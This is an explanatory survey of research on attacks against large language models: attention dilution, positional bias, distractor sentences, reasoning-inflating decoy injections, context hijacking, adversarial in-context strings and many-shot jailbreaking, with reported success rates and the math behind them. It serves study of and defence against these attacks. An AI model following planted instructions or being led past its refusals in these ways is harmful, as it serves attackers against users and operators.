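# Long-context and attention-hijacking attacks on large language models

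## How does a language model read a long prompt, and what can an attacker change?

A large language model continues a prompt one token at a time. A token is the unit the model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and appends it to the text. Developers train the models behind chat assistants to refuse harmful requests and to prioritize the operator's instructions over text from elsewhere. In long-context and attention-hijacking attacks, an attacker tries to defeat this training using only the prompt. In a long-context attack, the attacker fills the prompt with a lot of text, much of which may be harmless. In an attention-hijacking attack, the attacker inserts a short string or instruction that dominates what the model draws on just before it answers. Both attacks depend on attention, the mechanism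 by which a model uses its prompt.

### One sequence of tokens

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. The small open model Qwen3-0.6B has a native window of about 32,000 tokens, while the largest windows now hold a million or more, enough for roughly 10,000 passages of 100 tokens each.

The user typically writes only one part of a chat assistant's prompt, the request, which often follows several earlier turns. The operator supplies system instructions, and the software around the model may add documents, web pages or tool output. Fixed markers called template tokens show where each part begins and ends. A few of them always come between the end of the user's text and the first word of the answer.

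According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), these markers are meant to convey that system instructions outrank user messages, and that the model should use a tool's output as information but never follow it as a command. Nothing in the architecture enforces this ranking, because the model receives all the parts as one sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases, where a programmer can guarantee that the software never executes data as a command. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation.

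Ye and colleagues also measured how much the markers affect a model's internal state. They wrapped identical web text in five different role markers and trained a simple classifier to recover the marker from that state. Then they ran the classifier on an ordinary conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model's own reasoning scored 85% on the "reasoning" class with the correct markers in place and 83% with every marker removed. The wording alone was therefore almost enough to produce the internal state that the classifier associates with reasoning, which is a problem for a defence that relies on the markers. This was a single conversation, although they report similar results on other models.

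### The attention formula

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the architecture on which today's language models build. For each token, a transformer layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It gets them by multiplying the token's current representation by matrices learned in training. With the queries stacked in a matrix $Q$, the keys in $K$ and the values in $V$, attention is

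$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. To update one token, the model multiplies its query with the key of each token it can draw on, which gives one score per token. (The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps scores from growing just because the keys are long.) Softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. What comes out is a set of attention weights, each between 0 and 1, that add up to exactly 1. The update is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

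In models that generate text, a mask sets the attention score of every later token to minus infinity, so a token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. Text placed after a request therefore cannot change how the model represents the request, only what later tokens take from it. The last template token before the answer can draw on the entire prompt, so it is a natural place to look for the effect of an attack. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) look there in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, and note that attention is the only component that moves information between token representations.

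An attacker who works through the prompt controls some of the tokens but not the model's weight matrices. The attacker can therefore change the result of the attention formula in two main ways, by adding many terms to softmax's denominator or by adding a few terms with very high scores. These methods are not quite independent, because added tokens also bring their own values and, layer by layer, change the queries and keys of later tokens.

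### A worked example of dilution

Suppose one token has a score 8 higher than every other token, and all the others have equal scores. Among $n$ tokens its attention weight is

$$w=\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+(n-1)}$$

Since $e^{8}$ is about 2,981, the token gets about 75% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens. With the same score, it gets 23% at 10,000 tokens and about 3% at 100,000. Nakanishi (2025) explains in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* that the fraction's denominator gains a term with every token, while its numerator does not depend on the size of the context. To keep its 75% at 100,000 tokens, the token would need a score higher by $\ln(100)$, about 4.6, for a total lead of 12.6. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the general point that any fixed gap in scores is eventually outweighed as the number of tokens grows.

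This fall in weight is called attention dilution. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that it must happen in every softmax head that attends over the whole input, provided the model has a finite vocabulary and the input is long enough. The length required depends on the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, they measured an average spread of 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and 5.82 in the 7B version. A lead of 8 is therefore high for a typical head. At 4,000 tokens, a head with a spread of 5.69 can give at most about 7% of its weight to any one token.

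The sharpest head in Gemma 2B was well above the average, with a spread of 14.78. By the same arithmetic, such a head could still put 96% of its weight on a single token among 100,000. Even the original transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, and in later models too, a few sharp heads may be enough to find the relevant text. Models also learn sharpness. Nakanishi trained a small model with a free multiplier on the scores for each context size up to 1,024 tokens, and the learned multipliers grew with the logarithm of the size, which is the kind of correction needed for the $\ln(100)$ in the example. Heads do not all need the same correction, which is why *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that scaling every head's scores by one common factor is insufficient.

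A token's weight also does not fully determine the model's behaviour. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that dilution need not affect a layer's output. If the extra tokens contribute little of their own, a later normalisation step can restore the strength of the remaining signal. Dilution is a problem when the extra tokens do contribute, as Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observed in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to pick the relevant document out of its prompt. As the collection grew from 500 documents to 10,000, the relevant document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The overall size of that output shrank by only about 36%, so other documents now made up most of it. Some of the fall came from a drop in the relevant document's own scores, and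 the evidence comes from two small models. The single-token example therefore shows a pressure that grows with prompt length, but it does not predict what a given model will do with a given prompt.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) lists two other problems alongside dilution: the computation attention requires grows with the square of the context length, and early layers' contributions fade as a model gets deeper.

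### Safety training and refusal

A model trained only on general text will continue a harmful request much as it continues any other text. Developers therefore train it further on examples of harmful requests paired with the responses they want, usually refusals, and on human or automated judgements of which of two answers is better. This gives the model a strong but not absolute tendency to refuse, which takes effect very early in the answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, observe that a chat model without a written chain of thought has to choose whether to refuse before it produces its first token. Ben-Tov and colleagues likewise cite earlier work which found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response. If the model's internal state at the start of the answer does not lead to a refusal, the training does little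 to correct what follows.

In reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, the decision to refuse or comply also depends on those steps. Across four open models, Yamaguchi and colleagues found that fixing a particular reasoning trace made it much easier to predict whether the model would refuse or comply. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activations linked to refusal in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. This reversed the refusal in 39% of cases when the written reasoning was held fixed, and in 70% when it was removed. The written reasoning evidently reinforces a refusal, at least in that model. It also adds text to the context that an attacker could influence.

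Most safety examples are short. *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two widely used public datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, as relatively short, and adds 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens to fill the gap. A separate benchmark, also called *LongSafety* (2025), uses long safety-related contexts collected by hand, because so few datasets contained any. According to *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), most earlier benchmarks for planted instructions also used short prompts, of tens to a few hundred tokens, whereas real applications often process thousands or tens of thousands.

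Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that this might matter because safety training usually puts the refusal directly after the harmful request. A request separated from the answer by many pages would then look unlike anything in the training. They did not test this hypothesis.

### Who attacks, and with what access

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. The attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in material that the model reads for the user, who may never learn of it. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Liu and colleagues cite news reports that some authors hid instructions in their scientific manuscripts, in white or tiny type, to get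 good ratings from AI reviewers.

The planted instruction can ask for something a model would not normally refuse, such as approving a candidate. Refusal training is therefore of limited help against prompt injection, where the model has to work out whose instruction it is reading. Usage of the two terms varies. Ye and colleagues, for example, also count as prompt injection a user message that imitates a more privileged source, such as the system instructions. It is more practical to classify attacks by whether the user or somebody else wrote the hostile text, because that determines who is harmed and where a filter would have to sit.

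Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate how each change to a token would move the model towards the output they want. Attackers use these calculations to search for adversarial suffixes, which are short, usually unreadable strings appended to a request. An attacker with black-box access can only send text and read the answers. Someone who plants an instruction in a web page may not even know which model will read it, and may never see the response.

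Attackers can easily get white-box access to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and what they prepare on one model can also work on another. Shah and colleagues generated all their harmless filler with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested it on models from other developers, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Still, an attack success rate measured with full access to a model is weak evidence of what someone with only a chat window could achieve.

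The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which a judge decides that the attacker reached their goal. The judge may be a classifier, another model or a person. Two rates are comparable only under conditions that take some care to establish.

### Overload and diversion

The two parts of the attention formula that an attacker can change correspond roughly to two families of attack. One family, overload attacks, relies on the amount of text. Many-shot jailbreaking puts many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before the real request. Other attacks add filler, which is harmless text that only lengthens the prompt. Long reasoning can have a similar effect. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that long stretches of harmless reasoning weaken the model's internal refusal signal while attention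 shifts away from the harmful words.

Diversion attacks rely on a small amount of text with an outsized influence. Adversarial suffixes work this way, and so do planted instructions, which may take up a line or two in a document of thousands of tokens. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured this outsized influence for suffixes at the template tokens just before the answer.

In principle, an experiment can distinguish overload from diversion. An attack works by overload if any other text of the same length does the same damage, and by diversion if the damage remains after the experimenter cuts away most of the surrounding prompt. Real attacks do not always fit one category. Shah and colleagues found that filler on the topic of the request had far more effect than random web code. Their explanation, again untested, is that the relevant text draws attention to itself, which sounds much like diversion.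 The suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied nearly eliminated the harmful request's contribution in some layers, as one would expect from overload, even though they contained very few tokens. Many-shot prompts may work because of what the examples teach rather than the space they take up. Dilution should weaken a planted instruction in a long document as it does any other text, so on the arithmetic alone a longer document should offer some protection against it.

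## How does added text make a model's answers wrong?

Under dilution, any fact in a prompt should become harder to use as text accumulates around it, whether an attacker or an ordinary user adds the text. The worked example treated all positions in the prompt alike, but in practice the fact's position matters a good deal.

### Position in the prompt

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) summarises a 2023 finding, usually called "lost in the middle", that models retrieve information less reliably from the middle of a long prompt than from either end.

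Some recent models still show the effect strongly. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset inside about 8,000 tokens of filler and gave them to nine models. With the problem in the middle, a Qwen model solved 4% of them, MiMo-v2-Flash 22% and Kimi k2.5 40%. Repeating the problem in the middle raised MiMo-v2-Flash to 70% and Kimi k2.5 to 92% but did not help Qwen. When the second copy went at the end instead, all nine models came within 4 percentage points of their accuracy with the problem at the end alone. The failures were evidently caused by the problem's position rather than its difficulty. This is less clear at 64,000 tokens, where two of the four models with a measurable drop stayed 10 and 12 points short even with a copy at the end. Each condition used only 50 problems, so a 4-point difference is two problems, but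 the large drops are too big to be noise.

Some models favour the start of the prompt and others the end, and the preference changes with length, according to the literature review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026). The review also cites a finding that this bias hardly matters in practical document search, where a bad position weakens distracting passages as much as relevant ones. *LongGuard* (2026) also found the bias in classifiers that developers use as safety filters, with a gap of about 31 points between edge and middle positions in prompts of 16,000 tokens.

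There are two competing explanations for the bias against the middle of a prompt. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives the bias from the transformer's architecture and argues that it exists before any training. In its measurements over the first 100 training steps, the middle's disadvantage relative to the end of the prompt grew. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes the bias to what the training data requires the model to recall. Tasks that require recall from far back produced a preference for the start, tasks weighted towards recent material produced a preference for the end, and training on both produced the U-shaped curve. Both explanations could be partly right, since training might reinforce an existing bias. They differ mainly on how hard the bias would be to remove, and even the architectural explanation leaves open whether specialised training could remove it.

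An attacker who controls the text on both sides of a fact can use the bias to make the fact less influential without deleting it. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* points out that models can still use text in the middle, even if it is harder to use, so a developer who shortens prompts by cutting the middle may remove the answer.

### Length when retrieval works

Missing a fact in the middle of a prompt is a retrieval failure. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra length hurts performance even when retrieval succeeds. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then inserted unrelated text between the two. The evidence stayed in one piece at the start of the prompt, where it should be easiest to find. The problems came from GSM8K, multiple-choice exams, programming tasks and an artificial task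 of adding three numbers from a list of 50.

One study tested retrieval in a separate run by having models recite the evidence and the question, counting any deviation as a failure. With the prompt extended to 30,000 tokens, the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recited 970 of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, about as many as with the short prompts, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%. On an addition task, its accuracy fell by 59 points from a baseline of 96% within 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by only 8 points.

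The inserted text in these tests was a collection of essays, whose content might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank space. Llama still lost 48 points on the addition task with 30,000 space tokens. When they masked the inserted tokens, so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, it lost 50 points. Dilution is therefore probably not the only cause, because masked tokens get no attention weight and can't compete with the relevant tokens. The only remaining difference from a short prompt was the distance of 30,000 positions between the evidence and the question. Du and colleagues connect the loss to earlier work on biases towards certain positions that models acquire in training.

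The distance between the evidence and the question doesn't fully explain the errors either. When the blank space came before the evidence and the question came right after it, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral-7B, the other open model, lost up to 17. "Length alone" slightly overstates the finding, because these tests removed either the distance or the competing tokens, but never both. Masking may also cause errors of its own, since training is unlikely to have included such gaps. On the programming tasks, Llama lost 50 points with masked tokens but only 19.4 with spaces.

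The commercial models' scores in the study fell much less. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o lost nothing on the addition task, 1 point on the exam questions and 7 on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 scored about 6 points higher on GSM8K than without them. The table gives Claude identical results on two unrelated tasks, probably a copying error, so its figures are best ignored. Du and colleagues could not run the recitation check on these models, which sometimes refused to recite from a long prompt. The strong evidence for a pure length effect therefore comes from two small open models, and all five models predate the current generation.

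If length itself lowers accuracy, shortening the prompt should restore it. Du and colleagues tested this by having Mistral recite the evidence and then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only the recited text. With original prompts of about 26,000 tokens, this raised its GSM8K accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on document questions from RULER, a standard long-context benchmark. The method only works if the model can find the right evidence, and a model that copies out the relevant parts of a hostile document may copy the hostile part too.

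### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

An attacker can lower accuracy without adding thousands of tokens. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for single sentences that make reasoning models fail when appended to a math problem. In their method, CatAttack, one model proposes additions to a problem, a second attempts the altered problem, and a judge compares the answer with the known solution. Because reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, they ran the search on a cheaper stand-in, DeepSeek V3, for up to 20 rounds per problem.

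DeepSeek V3 had originally solved 1,618 of 2,000 problems, and the search made it fail on 574 of these, or 35%. Rajeev and colleagues then gave the 574 altered problems to the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, which got 114 wrong. When they checked the successful attacks by hand, only about 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals. For the rest, an answer marked wrong might have been correct for the altered problem.

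The problems that passed yielded three sentences that do not depend on the problem: a piece of general financial advice, a fact about cats, and a question suggesting a particular wrong number. Adding these to 225 fresh problems raised R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%, and raised that of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs to 8%, about 2.8 times its baseline. The paper's headline claim that errors triple is based on these figures.

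That claim needs some care, because the higher rates count the attack on a problem as successful if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. Suppose the baseline of 1.5% is the chance of an error on one attempt. Three independent attempts with sentences that had no effect would then produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time. Errors on the same problem are not independent, so 4.4% overstates the effect of chance, but the results for individual sentences are better evidence. For R1, the suggested number doubled the error rate and the financial advice multiplied it by 1.7. The fact about cats seems to have had no effect on R1 and to have raised the smaller model's errors by only 24%, although according to the abstract it more than doubled them. The 1.5% baseline is between three and four of the 225 problems. The suggested number's effect is also the least surprising of the three,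 because it gives the model a wrong answer to consider, while the other two sentences are merely irrelevant.

The added sentences also made responses longer. R1's response was more than twice its original length in 16.2% of cases, and OpenAI o1's was in 9.9%. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs, but it suggests that an attacker could also aim to lengthen responses.

### Making the model think longer

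*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt injection that makes a reasoning model write more tokens before answering but leaves the answer correct. The attacker plants a decoy problem in a web page, document or code repository that an application will read. The model works through the decoy, then answers the user's question as usual. Users often cannot see the extra tokens, and there is no wrong answer to reveal the attack. The operator pays for the tokens, and bears the extra cost alone if the user has a free account or a flat subscription.

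A simple puzzle can be a better decoy than a problem that people find very hard. Three reasoning models used an average of 8,923 reasoning tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 21,080 on a simple Sudoku. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model uses the most tokens on long tasks made up of many small steps that it can check, because each check may send it back to an earlier step. On a very hard problem, it cannot check whether a step is right, so it is less likely to keep revising.

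On o1, the attack raised average reasoning from about 920 tokens to 13,500, and accuracy was 100%. The CatAttack sentences raised it only to about 1,610 tokens but reduced accuracy to 80%. GPT-5 normally used 560 reasoning tokens on these questions and up to 27.7 times as many under attack. The largest increase on any dataset was 46-fold, and the increase for coding agents that read poisoned files was more than twelvefold. Kumar and colleagues ran many of the comparisons on only 50 questions, but the effects are large enough that the small sample is not much of a concern.

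One version of the decoy works on any page, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a filter built for this attack can recognise it. Another version ties the decoy to facts on the page that the model needs for its answer, so a filter that removes the decoy may also remove those facts. This second version was weaker in their worked example, producing about 15 times the normal amount of reasoning, compared with 28 times for the first. The attack belongs to the diversion family, and a test that only scores answers would miss it.

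### Context hijacking

True, relevant text can still mislead a model. When asked for the tennis player Rafael Nadal's best sport, the 2019 model GPT-2 correctly answers "tennis". In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put repeated copies of a true statement, that Nadal is not good at basketball, before the question. The smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, answered "basketball" after two copies, the 24-layer version after eight, and the 36-layer version after eleven. This is context hijacking, in which true statements about similar items lead the model to a wrong answer. The name refers to the effect on the answer and does not imply that anyone measured attention.

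To explain the pattern, Li and colleagues replace language with a simple classification task. Each item is a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, and a hidden direction $w^*$ determines its label, $y=\mathrm{sign}(\langle w^*,x\rangle)$. The hidden direction differs from prompt to prompt but stays near an average that the model can memorise, much as GPT-2 has memorised facts about Nadal. In training, every prompt contains $n$ correctly labelled examples and one unlabelled query. In the test, the prompt instead contains $N$ copies of a single hijacking example,

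$$x_{\mathrm{hc}}=(I-w^*w^{*\top})\,x_{\mathrm{query}},\qquad y_{\mathrm{hc}}=-y_{\mathrm{query}}$$

The added example is the query moved onto the boundary between the two labels and given the opposite label. An item slightly past the boundary would have that label, so the example counts as true. No true example with the opposite label can be closer to the query.

The model is a linear transformer, which has attention layers but no softmax. Li and colleagues prove that such a model with $L$ layers can carry out $L$ steps of gradient descent, a standard method of fitting a rule to data by repeated small corrections. It starts from the memorised average and adjusts it to the examples in the prompt. The best size for each correction turns out to be proportional to $1/(nL)$, up to logarithmic factors. A model trained on longer prompts, or one with more layers, therefore moves less at each step.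 With few hijacking examples, it hardly leaves its memorised answer. With more of them,

$$\text{error rate}\le c_1-c_2\left(1-\tilde{\Theta}\left(\frac{Nd}{nL}\right)\right)^{L}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants and $\tilde{\Theta}$ again hides constant and logarithmic factors. The bound gets worse with more hijacking examples and better with more training examples per prompt or more layers.

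The three quantities do not matter equally. If $Nd/n$ is 0.5 and we ignore the hidden factors, the term raised to the power $L$ is 0.50 with one layer and 0.60 with eight, and it stays below 0.61 at any depth. Doubling the number of hijacking examples cuts the eight-layer figure to 0.34, and doubling $n$ as well brings it back to 0.60. By this formula, adding layers helps only up to a limit, while the attacker can keep adding examples. In experiments with small trained linear transformers, accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing, as hijacking examples accumulated. It fell more slowly in models that were deeper or had trained on longer prompts.

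A linear model can show that ordinary learning from examples is enough to produce context hijacking, even when the model has no flaw and the prompt contains no false statement. It cannot show how attention weights shift in a real model, because without softmax the weights do not have to add up to a fixed total, so added text does not dilute them. The formula is also an upper bound under idealised assumptions, including that the trained model has found the best possible gradient descent. The larger versions of GPT-2 are wider as well as deeper, so their greater resistance may not come from depth. The version that Li and colleagues published at the NeurIPS 2025 conference adds support from real-world experiments.

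### Strings added to the examples

An older attack also works through examples in the prompt, but it adds meaningless text to them. Developers often put a few labelled examples before a question to show a model what to do, which is called in-context learning. In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) appended a few tokens to each example and left the user's question unchanged. They used white-box access to choose tokens meant to make the model give the same label for every question. They assumed the attacker was a model publisher who controls the built-in examples.

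With eight examples in the prompt and "positive" as the fixed label, the attack reduced LLaMA3.1-8b's accuracy on negative film reviews from 81% to 0%. Its accuracy on positive reviews rose to 100% because it labeled every review positive. With two examples, accuracy on negative reviews fell only from 86% to 73.4%. The attack worked better with more examples, but each example carried its own string, so the attacker also had more tokens to work with.

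Adding clean examples from the same task helped. Against the four-example attack on one of the review datasets, clean examples placed before the corrupted ones recovered 81% of the accuracy Vicuna-7b had lost on negative reviews, and 74% of what LLaMA-13b had lost. They recovered nothing for either model when placed after the corrupted examples. The newer LLaMA3.1-8b recovered about 40% in either order.

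Zhou and colleagues offer attention maps as a possible explanation. A map for LLaMA-7b, made from one prompt, shows the largest attention weights on two of the added tokens when the model predicts the label. Another shows the model attending mostly to the first examples in the prompt, which would explain why clean examples work better at the front. That explanation does not fit LLaMA3.1-8b, and clean examples mostly worked better at the back in the paper's jailbreak tests.

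They present the attention map as an illustration, and it cannot establish that attention to the added tokens causes the wrong label. The map comes from a single prompt, and a token with a large attention weight may still have little influence, because its influence also depends on its value vector. The added tokens might also attract attention and change the label through separate mechanisms. A causal test would reduce the attention to those tokens, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the correct label returns.

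## Why do hundreds of examples in a prompt wear down refusals?

The attack by Zhou and colleagues relied on meaningless strings attached to the examples in a prompt. In many-shot jailbreaking, the examples themselves wear down refusals, because each one shows an assistant complying with a request it should refuse. Many-shot jailbreaking uses an ability that developers want their models to have, so they can't simply train that ability away.

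### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, and it works even without instructions. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes a prompt that pairs English words with their French translations, after which the model translates the next English word. The model's weights don't change, so the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. Researchers first demonstrated the ability in GPT-3, and it also helps with summarisation, arithmetic and tasks the model has never seen before. Performance usually improves with more examples.

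A user can teach a model undesirable behaviour in the same way. Researchers had already done so with a handful of examples, but short context windows left little room for more. According to Anthropic's post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), context windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay. A year later, some could hold hundreds of examples.

### The 2024 experiments

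*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) tested the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Developers have since replaced all five, so the success rates are only of historical interest. Each prompt contained a fictitious dialogue of up to 256 exchanges, followed by the real request. The tasks were harmful requests, yes/no questions from personality tests (where the harmful answer is, for example, the one a psychopath would give), and harmless questions that a jailbroken model would answer with an insult.

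For harmful requests, they report the share of responses from Claude 2.0 that a classifier judged to be harmful:

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

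The longest of these prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate was still rising at that length. Other behaviours took fewer examples. About eight made Claude 2.0 insult the user half the time. With more than 128 examples, all five models gave the harmful answer to the psychopathy questions almost every time, although a yes or no is a much smaller concession than a page of harmful instructions.

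A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on 200 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public benchmark. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of the behaviours. The best earlier black-box attack that HarmBench's developers had tried on Claude 2.0 succeeded on 2%.

The examples' content mattered as well as their number. When the real request was about deception, examples drawn only from the discrimination category had no effect. Examples from a mix of all the other categories worked about as well as examples of deception. Both kinds of prompt contained the same number of examples, so length alone cannot explain the difference. Claude 2.0 apparently needed enough variety to infer that the assistant in the dialogue complies with everything, rather than with one type of request. (Harmless examples can weaken refusals too, so harmful content is not the whole explanation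 either.)

The basic attack requires access to a developer's programming interface, because ordinary chat websites do not let users write the assistant's earlier turns. Anil and colleagues also tried other labels for the two speakers. This changed how effective the attack was at a given number of examples, but hardly changed how fast additional examples helped. Over the first few exchanges, the model's internal representations of unrelated labels came to resemble those of the real user and assistant labels. Ye and colleagues found that wording alone can make a model treat text as coming from a particular role, which suggests the same weakness.

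### Results on newer models

Anthropic briefed other developers before publishing and added mitigations to its own systems, so the 2024 rates are a poor guide to later models. Newer results show lower rates on several commercial models, but the attack still works to some extent.

In 2025, Shah and colleagues used many-shot jailbreaking as a baseline for their own attack. The baseline succeeded in 12.5% to 50% of attempts across four models, with the lowest rate on a Mistral model. They note that the openly harmful examples in a many-shot prompt make it easier for an input filter to catch.

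When Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the number of examples from 32 to 256 in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, the success rate on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 22% to 39.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were more resistant, with rates of 10.7% and 12.1% at 256 examples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples, so adding more does not always help the attacker.

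Some of these figures are hard to interpret. The paper's main table is labelled as using 32 examples, but its rates for Llama (63.5%) and Qwen (39.5%) are the ones the text reports for 64 and 256 examples. At least one label must be wrong, so it is unclear how many examples were used to get the table's 10.2% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts may also have been short, since another table lists an average of 2,649 tokens for GPT-4o, less than a twentieth of the longest prompts in 2024. The low rates on commercial models could therefore partly reflect a weaker version of the attack.

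The most recent models with published results accept images as well as text. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5 still succeed more often as the number of harmful examples increases. The basic pattern from 2024 has therefore persisted through at least two years of safety work, although success rates measured with different judges and requests are not comparable.

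### The power law

A success rate is uninformative when an attack almost never works. One that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one that succeeds once in 10 million would both score 0% in a test of a few hundred. Anil and colleagues therefore also looked at the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, and took the negative of its logarithm. This negative log-likelihood is 0 for an answer that is certain and increases as the answer becomes less likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. On every task they tested, it followed

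$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful response}\mid n\text{ examples})\right]=Cn^{-\alpha}+K$$

where $C$ sets the height of the curve, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls, and $K$ is the level it approaches as the number of examples grows without limit. This is a power law. If $K$ is 0, the curve becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

Suppose that $C$ is 4, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $K$ is 0 (these numbers are invented). With one example, the harmful answer has a negative log-probability of 4 nats, so its probability is $e^{-4}$, or about 2%. With 16 examples, the negative log-probability falls to 1 nat and the probability rises to 37%. With 256 examples, they are 0.25 nats and 78%. Now suppose that safety training doubles $C$ to 8. The attacker then needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability, such as 64 instead of 16 for 37%. In general the factor is $2^{1/\alpha}$,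 which would be 16 if $\alpha$ were 0.25.

Raising $C$ therefore delays the attack, but a long enough prompt still succeeds. A larger $K$ would cap the probability of success. For example, a $K$ of 0.7 would keep it below 50% however many examples the attacker added. Anil and colleagues found that training mostly changed $C$, but Ackerman and Panickssery, who replicated the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also flattened the curve.

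Converting nats into a probability in this way makes sense for one-word answers. For a longer answer, the measure adds up the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens, and the values for Claude 2.0 on harmful requests reached hundreds of nats. The probability of that exact text is nearly zero even when the attack usually works, because the model could phrase a harmful answer in many other ways. The power law is therefore better evidence of a steady trend than of the success rate at any given prompt length.

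Larger models were often more vulnerable. Within the Claude 2.0 family, they tended to need fewer examples to reach a given probability, and their curves had a larger $\alpha$. But an appendix to the paper reports that in an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula with the same exponent for every size accurately fit the results on two harmless tasks, with size affecting only the level of the curve. The same formula did not fit the psychopathy questions. Size therefore seems to speed up learning from examples on only some tasks. All of this evidence comes from a single developer's models. Newer results don't show a simple relationship either, since the large DeepSeek-V3 resisted the attack better than two much smaller open models.

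### Where could the curve come from?

The same kind of curve appears on tasks unrelated to safety. Anil and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 increasing numbers of examples from six question-answering datasets, on subjects including logic, trivia and common sense. The negative log-likelihood of the desired answers again followed power laws. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If so, it would be hard to remove one without damaging the other. But similar curves are fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because quite different processes can produce power laws.

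They also worked out one process that does. In their simplified model, a single attention head gives equal weight to the end of each example and averages the values there. The average over $n$ random examples typically differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Differences in opposite directions cancel out to a first approximation, leaving an effect proportional to their variance, and therefore to $1/n$. The probability of success then approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1.

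Dilution can also produce the same exponent. Some attention always goes to the special token that marks the start of the prompt, and this token's share falls roughly as $1/n$ as the number of examples $n$ grows. In both cases the exponent is the same for every model, so the calculation does not explain why larger Claude models had steeper curves. Anil and colleagues left testing whether real models do anything like this to future work.

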